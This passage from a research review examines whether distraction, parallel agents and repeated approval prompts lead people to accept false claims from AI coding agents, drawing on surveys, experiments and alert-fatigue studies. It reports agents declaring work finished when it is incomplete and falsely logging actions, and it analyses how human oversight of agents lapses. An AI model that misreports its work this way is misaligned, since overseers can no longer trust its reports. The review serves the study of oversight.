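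People with more at stake spent longer on each diagnosis when they had the AI's help, but they made significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong. That measure includes people who would have been wrong anyway, so Johnson also looked at cases where a person's own first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. The typical participant kept the right diagnosis 42% of the time when little was at stake and 33% of the time when more was. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = .054).

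When little was at stake, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis. With more at stake, this link disappeared or reversed. Johnson suggests that the task was so difficult that people were unsure of their own judgment, and that the pressure then made them defer to the AI. Thinking longer doesn't help much if someone can't tell which of two diagnoses is right.

Money had the opposite effect in the film experiments and Shaw and Nave's third study, where people followed fewer wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy. Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems contained everything needed to work out the answer, and feedback showed people when they had gone wrong. On the film questions, many people could have remembered the right answer or declined to answer, whereas Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis every time. Motivation seems to help most when people have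 some way to act on their doubts, but the tasks were very different and Johnson's study was small.

### No experiments with a second task

The developer in the meeting is distracted rather than short of time, since she could look at the report for ten minutes if she stopped listening. To measure the effect of distraction, researchers would have to compare people who judge an AI's claims while doing a second task with people who only judge the claims. A limited search found no such experiments, although some may exist.

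The deadline experiments can't show how distraction affects people's acceptance of wrong answers, because participants could give an answer their full attention while they looked at it. Someone with a second task may forget the first half of a report by the time she reads the second half. She may also return to the report later and catch the mistake, which participants couldn't do once their time ran out.

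A deadline also gives people a reason to accept the AI's answer, since copying it is the fastest way to finish. A second task doesn't necessarily do that, because someone listening to a colleague in a meeting can leave the report open and decide afterward. Whether she waits probably depends on how easy it is to wait, which none of the deadline experiments measured.

Older research on automation did use second tasks, and Rosbach and colleagues note that it links wrong reliance mainly to multitasking, though researchers have also seen it in people with a single task when the system's output is complicated to check. But in the gauge experiments on automation complacency, people could recognise a failure as soon as they looked at the needle. A person who reads a false sentence from an AI assistant may still not see that it is false, so a second task could increase errors much less with AI assistants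 than it did in the gauge experiments.

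## Does supervising several AI agents divide attention?

In the gauge experiments, researchers gave people several tasks at once. Developers who use AI agents now often create the same conditions themselves. While an agent spends ten minutes building a feature, for example, the developer may divide her attention by starting a second agent on another feature or joining a meeting. Interviews and surveys describe these conditions fairly well but contain much less evidence about what developers end up believing.

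### Waiting, switching and reading reports

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers identified seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring the agent, waiting for it, reviewing its work, teaching it, fixing things by hand and updating material that agents can reuse. The older framework they started from, which covers people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots, has no separate stage for waiting.

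While waiting for one agent, people often start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people who were very experienced at running agents in parallel, most of them researchers or research interns. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. On average, they spent about 45% of their coding time running several sessions and 49% running just one.

Each agent stops when it needs something or has finished, whatever the developer is doing. All 14 interviewees said keeping up took extra effort. They often missed questions and errors, and one described coming back to a session and finding it stuck. Another said that by the time they got back to the first agent, they could not remember what they had told it to do.

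Missing an agent's question mostly causes delays, since an agent waiting for an answer hasn't given the developer false information. Forgetting the assignment is more dangerous, because she needs to remember what she asked for to notice that the agent did something else.

Agents also send approval prompts, which are requests for permission to take an action such as deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that to judge a prompt well, a person has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, past actions and current state, and that current interfaces give little help with this. Someone supervising four agents has to keep track of all this for each one. Remembering it for three agents while judging a prompt from the fourth is a cognitive load, much like remembering a string of digits in a laboratory experiment.

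Some evidence comes from office work outside programming. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley spent eight months studying a technology company with 200 employees. Their interviews covered engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Fortune (2026). Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that employees ran AI in the background while they drafted documents, reviewed code or sat in meetings, and that some ran several agents at once. The example of the developer in the meeting is therefore realistic. Ye also warned that constant switching can impair judgment and increase errors, but observation and interviews can't show whether it did at this company.

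### Claims that are cheap to check

An agent's report usually contains several claims, and some take much longer to check than others.

| Claim | Quick check | What the quick check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | Try the feature once | Missing parts and unusual cases |
| "All tests pass" | Run the tests again | Whether the tests cover the feature |
| "The source says X" | Open the source and search for X | Better sources that the agent never opened |
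| "I found all of them" | Look over the list | Anything that isn't on the list |
| "I need to run this command" | Read the command | Side effects elsewhere |

In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that 41% often had agents report work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken. A developer who checks quickly will catch some of these cases, such as a button that does nothing, but will miss a feature that works in the one case they try and fails in the others.

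Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee AI agents. The developers rarely watched agents while they worked and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code. Another thought that if people could guarantee good tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

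Several developers acknowledged that using tests as a shortcut is only as reliable as the tests, which agents sometimes also write. *FeatureArc* found that when an agent's feature passed the agent's own tests, this was little evidence that the feature worked.

Developers took other shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, they skimmed summaries, and they trusted the agent more when they had less expertise than it did. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. But another read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code.

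The interviews show that developers accept claims on partial evidence, but they don't show that divided attention is the reason. Reading code that someone else wrote is slow, so a developer with a single agent and plenty of time might use any of these shortcuts. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. In Wu and colleagues' survey a year later, only 38% said they relied on automated tests to review an agent's code, while 56% inspected the changes themselves.

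### Careful with code, less careful with prompts

In that survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Someone using one agent on many files could have given the same answer, so the 58% figure doesn't show how many people struggle to keep track of several agents.

Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often did this for at least one type, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference could easily be chance, so reviewing code carefully evidently doesn't make people careful with approval prompts.

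The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it counts anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type, the share of developers who did so ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat these approvals as a habit, not as mistakes.

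Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who know agents well prefer to watch them work and step in when something looks wrong.

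One result does connect divided attention with acceptance. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more. The correlation was weak (ρ = .236, or about 6% of the variation in people's rankings), and not understanding the agents' code may be what makes them harder to monitor. Developers may also approve code without believing that it works. These are developers' own accounts of what they approve. An experiment with 1,053 testers, described in the next section, measured approvals directly.

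### Four agents and a five-minute check

Even a supervisor with perfect concentration can run out of time. Suppose the developer has four agents, each of which reports every 12 minutes. On average, she gets a report every 3 minutes. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, she can check at most 3/5 of the reports, or 60%. In general:

largest share she can check = time between one agent's reports / (number of agents × time per check)

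| Agents | Reports per hour | Largest share she can check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 80% |
| 4 | 20 | 60% |
| 6 | 30 | 40% |

With three or more agents, she can check 12 reports an hour if she does nothing else, and the rest go unchecked. If she also spends a minute after each report telling the agent what to do next, instructing four agents takes 20 minutes of every hour, and she can check only 40% of their reports. If she spends half of the remaining 40 minutes listening to a meeting, she can check 20%.

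Five minutes is a plausible time for checking an agent's work on a modest task. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged finished answers from a web-browsing agent, one at a time. They took just under four minutes per answer on average, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

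Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Going by the published averages, people using the agent's ordinary display accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%) and 22 of 24 right ones (92%). They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones (d' of about 1.5) but leaned towards accepting (c of about −0.6). A redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions didn't reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted, but it made them more confident when they accepted one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

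If the developer's checks are no better than that, and she checks a random 60% of the reports and accepts the rest, she accepts about two-thirds of the false ones. Checking every report would only bring this down to 46%. Code reports may be easier or harder to check than web answers, but either way, rationing her checks for lack of time adds to her mistakes even if distraction doesn't affect her judgment.

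She could do better by choosing which reports to check. She could also make each agent wait until she has checked its last report. With this wait, four agents would produce 12 reports an hour instead of 20, all of them checked, and each agent would be idle for 8 of every 20 minutes. But people start extra agents because they don't want to wait, and one of Long and colleagues' interviewees already described being slow to notice that an agent had stopped as wasting the agent's time.

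Other people's agents also add to the work a person has to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% said they had more proposed code changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### Better tracking without better checking

Software can make several agents easier to follow. Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. They tested it on 16 people, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to complete six similar tasks without it.

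| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. Nine people saw no difference in how easy it was to verify an agent's output, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it. Some felt they had thought less or knew less about the work with the tool, because they no longer had to piece together what each agent was doing. One was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work in depth.

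The tool seems to solve the problem of missed messages. Its effect on false claims is unknown, because participants didn't have to review the code and the researchers didn't measure how accurately participants verified it. If a tool lets someone run an extra agent but doesn't make checking faster, the calculation above suggests that more reports will go unchecked.

### Tired supervisors

Supervising AI may also wear people out. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies and announced the results in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. According to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Her example of such oversight is reading and interpreting a language model's text, which a person can do with a single tool.

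In the same survey, 14% of people who used AI said they had at some point had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue, and their answers don't distinguish a single afternoon of fatigue from a year of it.

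The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* adds that people who said they had experienced "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors. That is the survey's closest link to false claims, but people counted their own errors, which could be anything from a wrong figure to a missed deadline. The rate of "brain fry" ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing, perhaps because some jobs involve both more AI and more strain. BCG surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether the AI use or the strain came first. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI.

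If the fatigue is real, it differs from cognitive load, so experiments that give people a second task may not predict well how a tired person judges a report.

### How the work differs from a laboratory task

Agent supervision and the laboratory tasks have divided attention in common, but not much else.

| | Typical laboratory load task | Supervising agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | The experiment sets it, often in seconds | The supervisor can usually let a report wait |
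| Second task | Hard to put down | Often possible to put down while reading |
| Delays | Usually short | Minutes or hours between giving a task and reading the report |
| Tests and records | None | Tests, logs, sources and the work itself |
| Returning later | Not possible | Usually possible until someone acts on the claim |
| Expertise | Often irrelevant, as with invented words | Often high, but not always in the matter at hand |
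| Signs of falsehood | Researchers often label false statements | Usually none |

Several of these differences should protect the supervisor, especially the chance to return to a report and check it against the records. These conditions could eliminate an effect that depends on someone being interrupted within a second of learning that a statement is false.

Being able to check an agent's report later protects a supervisor only if she does it. A report marked "done" doesn't include a reminder to come back to it, and after an hour she may have forgotten what she was unsure about. Some claims also need checking before she acts on them. If she approves a command that deletes a database, reading the log afterwards won't restore it. Expertise also helps less than it seems to when people give agents the work they know least about, as some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees did.

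But the missing labels make her job harder than the laboratory task. Because other differences make it easier, the size of a laboratory effect isn't a useful estimate of the effect on her.

### Wrong answers from three tasks at once

The first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies comes closest to this situation. Twelve people had a web-browsing agent work on three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, listing all of a website's appetizers that contained tuna, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

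One participant wanted extra side dishes with the pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant read and believed the entry, but the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

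These people were running several tasks when they accepted false claims, one of which they could have checked by looking at the cart. But nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison, so the aquarium mistakes might have happened anyway. The 12 people in the later study saw only one answer at a time and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

The developer interviews, the surveys and the ParallelPilot study describe people who run several agents, miss their messages, approve some actions without close review and find the work tiring. None measured whether people believed false claims. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge wrong answers, but they didn't test whether the same person accepts more wrong answers when supervising four agents than when supervising one.

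## Do people check less as AI output piles up?

Even a developer with one agent and no meetings can receive more requests and reports than she wants to read. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An afternoon of requests may affect people differently than months of use, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

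The clearest evidence on checking within a single session comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text shown in the prompt was changed, so approving it did no harm.

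Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is steep, but most testers approved the command no matter how early they saw it. If everyone had refused as often as the early group, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, so session length accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals.

Even those 36 may have another cause, because people who click "approve" without reading get through prompts faster and are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point or how many testers saw it late. Suppose careful testers refuse 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 3%, however late in the session they see them. If half of the testers who see the prompt early are careful, but only one in 14 of those who see it late, the refusal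 rates are about 17% and 5%, although nobody has become less careful. The two groups would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole decline, so at least some testers probably did pay less attention as the session went on.

Testers may have approved the command without believing it was safe, because they thought damage to a test environment didn't matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers might have refused the same command on their own machines. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

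Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary prompts the testers refused, so we can't say whether their discrimination or their bias changed during the session. Suppose they started out refusing 3% of ordinary prompts, the rate at which people refuse prompts in everyday use. If they still refused 3% late in the session, their discrimination (d') fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their discrimination stayed the same and they had become more willing to approve everything. The two cases differ by only five refusals per 200 ordinary prompts.

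Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, and a low human score supported that decision. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, but not to doubt the count. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down. The testers were "paid developers", according to a chart caption he quotes, so most could presumably have understood the command if they had read it.

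### People do reject plans

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Neither the 97% approval rate nor the figure for rejected plans measures how carefully people review. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of those. People may also reject a plan to ask for changes, without having found a mistake.

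People probably don't become passive about everything an agent sends them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back on the agent's response about 46% of the time. People who approve prompts without a close look evidently still judge other things. In the survey of 203 developers, careful code reviewers often approved prompts this way.

Plans and prompts differ in several ways that could explain this. A plan describes what the agent will do, and a user can compare it with what she wants. A prompt interrupts the work, usually shows a technical command and often looks like the one before it. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

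An agent's finished report resembles both. It is in ordinary language, like a plan, but the developer may see forty in an afternoon and have nothing to do except say OK, so the 5% refusal rate is a poor guide to how many false statements she would catch in the fortieth. No one appears to have published an experiment that planted false statements at different points in a long series of reports.

Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports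 don't show how often automatic approval causes damage, since people rarely write one when nothing goes wrong.

### Getting used to a warning

One possible reason for the decline within a session is habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. A person who has seen the same box fifty times may click before taking in the words, even if she means to read them.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined as the warnings recurred, then partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions phone apps requested. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing, which is good evidence that familiarity caused much of it.

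A habit can also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to consent when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. A developer who has clicked "I agree" for years may therefore approve an AI agent's requests out of habit, even the first time she uses it.

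But people don't end up ignoring every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The warnings differed in design, frequency and how often the threat was real, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made people take notice.

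Doctors and nurses have a similar problem, called alert fatigue. Their software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them about overdue tests, and they dismiss many of the messages. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. A clinician was 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Clinicians also acted on fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

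Two of the study's other results don't fit the idea that volume alone wears people down. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians' response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Ignoring a reminder may have been reasonable if it repeated something the clinician already knew. The results suggest that the number of messages that arrive together, and the number that are useless, matter more than the number a person has seen over the years.

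Users of coding agents describe something like habituation. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

If people reliably gave risky requests special attention, more of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. But people can do this only after they notice that a request is risky, and habituation makes the risk harder to notice.

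People may also decide not to read the AI's output. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that some users deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, which is consistent with weighing effort against benefit. Others had lapses they didn't notice at the time, and some kept interacting with the AI without thinking much about its answers. A log of approvals would look the same in all of these cases.

### Looking for something that hardly ever appears

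People also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Although people miss a larger share of tools when tools are rare, they miss fewer in total, 0.3 per hundred images compared with 3.5 when tools are common. But airport screeners and people who approve an agent's commands are there to catch rare dangers, so the share they miss matters more to them than the total.

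In later experiments with images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people missed them more often but also raised fewer false alarms. Rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to tell targets from other items. If approval prompts work the same way, people who rarely see dangerous commands should miss them more often but also refuse fewer ordinary ones.

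*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people who watch for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and as the watch gets longer.

Two studies of approval prompts used far more bad requests than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group of 34 approved or denied each of the agent's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers saw a conventional approval prompt for each of 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

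| | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused | Share of ordinary requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

People refused a much larger share of bad requests in the studies where these were common, even though some of those requests were easy to miss or excuse and Anthropic's dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious. In Yan's group, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 12 let it read private messages.

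Divided attention, habituation and rarity could each have lowered the score of Anthropic's testers, so the comparison can't show that rarity was responsible. People in the two smaller studies only reviewed requests, and fewer than 20 of them. Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts.

Another reason rarity and habituation are hard to separate in Anthropic's experiment is that, by the fiftieth prompt, a tester has both seen fifty similar boxes and gone fifty prompts without a dangerous command. If habituation is the main problem, changing how the prompts look should help. If rarity is the main problem, people should do better when they see dangerous commands more often, even if the prompts all look alike.

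Giving people more information also helps them reject unsafe requests, but they take longer to decide. Hossain and colleagues showed another group the user's original instructions, the agent's relevant earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do. This group approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% among people shown the conventional prompt, but its median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, someone with 200 prompts would need almost two hours to answer them.

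### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Few studies follow the same people for weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with an AI chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

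Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on new items that people judged alone straight afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from people calling more fake items real. They recognised real items about as well as before. The Spinozan account predicts this pattern for people who are short of attention, though people who had grown tired of looking for signs of fakery might show it too.

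The decline is the difference between two tests that people took right after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a comparison with performance before the study started. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be chance (p = .127). Rani and colleagues suggest that people became briefly dependent on the chatbot, or tired, and had partly recovered by the next session.

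A single session doesn't seem to have this effect. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the AI, then went back to 60% on new items they judged alone.

The four-week study had no comparison group that took the same tests without a chatbot. People may have put less effort into the last test of their third 40-minute session. They discussed only 12 items with the chatbot over the month, which is very light use compared with 20 hours a week. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot classified wrongly, so the study can't show whether people became more willing to accept its mistakes.

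Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by how their written comments changed. They classed 14 of the 67 (21%) as shifting from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance, and 8 as becoming more sceptical of it. This sorting deserves little weight, because the researchers quote the same participant, who reported having been "fairly passive", as an example of both groups.

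### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, which cover much heavier use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic's explanation is that, with experience, people move from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

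This makes it hard to say whether experienced users check less. They look at fewer individual actions but are still watching. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted more automatic approval but not yet changed the setting.

Interruptions aren't a good measure of checking either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking whether its reports are true. Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so the records can't show what share of the agent's mistakes new and experienced users caught.

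The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The analysis covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Perhaps these users trusted the agent from the start. If 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do, the automatic approval rate is 20%. If all 20 of the trusting users then become heavy users but only 30 of the others do, the rate among heavy users is 40%, even though nobody has changed their behavior.

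### Does use lead to trust, or trust to use?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports about confidence, so they don't show whether people check less as AI output piles up.

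Confidence in the AI may have made people think less. But skipping checks could also have kept their confidence high by hiding the AI's mistakes. Or people may have been most confident in the AI on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how much they thought, and it didn't measure whether they accepted anything false.

Following people over time only partly solves this, because other things change as well. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at an academic institute three times over about six months. By the last survey, everyone who responded used ChatGPT and 96% used it daily, so there was no comparison group of non-users.

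Researchers can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who uses AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 592 people in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. One group had to use a chatbot for two small tasks, another did the tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with the option of using the chatbot.

People who had been made to use the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone used it about as often as the control group, so the difference came from using the chatbot rather than from practice at working alone. Those made to use the chatbot were also less inclined to think that working alone was faster, although people who chose the chatbot for later tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't.

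Yu and colleagues counted people as using the chatbot if they sent it at least one message, whether or not they accepted its answer. Some only wanted to check their own work. The later tasks came right after the first ones, so people may just have kept doing what they were doing. The experiment is good evidence that using AI leads to more use in the short term, but it didn't test whether people check less.

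People who use AI more can accept more false claims even if they stay just as careful. If their use rises from 27.7% to 44.5% of tasks and they still follow the same share of wrong answers, they accept about 60% more wrong answers.

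## Which measures separate acceptance from guessing and sensible reliance?

The total number of false claims that people accept rises with use, so researchers usually measure the share of false claims accepted. That share can also rise for more than one reason, and distraction can distort each of the common measures.

### Follow rates

The follow rate is the share of AI answers that a person adopts:

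follow rate on wrong answers = wrong answers adopted / wrong answers shown

follow rate on correct answers = correct answers adopted / correct answers shown

Suppose distraction raises the rate at which people follow wrong answers from 60% to 70%. If the rate for correct answers also rises, from 90% to 94%, people have become more willing to accept any answer (c changes but d' doesn't). If the rate for correct answers instead falls to 86%, people have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

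A single score that combines the two rates can hide this difference, because it improves whenever people follow more advice from a system that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

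People can also give the AI's wrong answer without being influenced by it, as in Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would make a certain mistake on their own, and an AI that suggests the same wrong answer persuades a third of the other 60. The follow rate is then 60%. If distraction makes the question harder, 55 people might make the mistake on their own. If the AI again persuades a third of the rest, the follow rate rises to 70%, although people are no easier to persuade. To rule this out, researchers need to know how people answer without the AI, both with and without the distraction.

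### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is 0 if she keeps her estimate and 1 if she adopts the AI's. It is negative if she moves away from the advice, a shift that the measure in the pathology study could not show.

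The weight measures influence, which can be good or bad. Moving from 40 to 55 greatly improves the estimate if the true value is 57, but makes it worse if the true value is 41. Researchers therefore have to split the results by whether the advice was more accurate than the first estimate.

Averages can also mislead. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, before and after seeing a language model's advice. In the bean task, the weights people gave the advice mostly clustered around two values, so an average described few people well. The share of cases counted as reliance also depended on the cut-off. It was 79.7% if any movement towards the advice counted, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

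The formula is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after seeing advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5.

Distraction can produce a misleading weight. A person who never reads the advice scores 0, just like someone who reads it carefully and rejects it. A person who forgets her first estimate may make a new one. If she goes from 30 to 40 and the advice was 60, she scores 0.33 even if she ignored it. If she goes from 50 to 40 with the same advice, she scores −1.

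### Switching to the AI or keeping an answer

For questions with right and wrong answers, two measures look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer / cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers she keeps / cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answers and can then change her own.

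| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Cases | She ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%. Her relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 75%.

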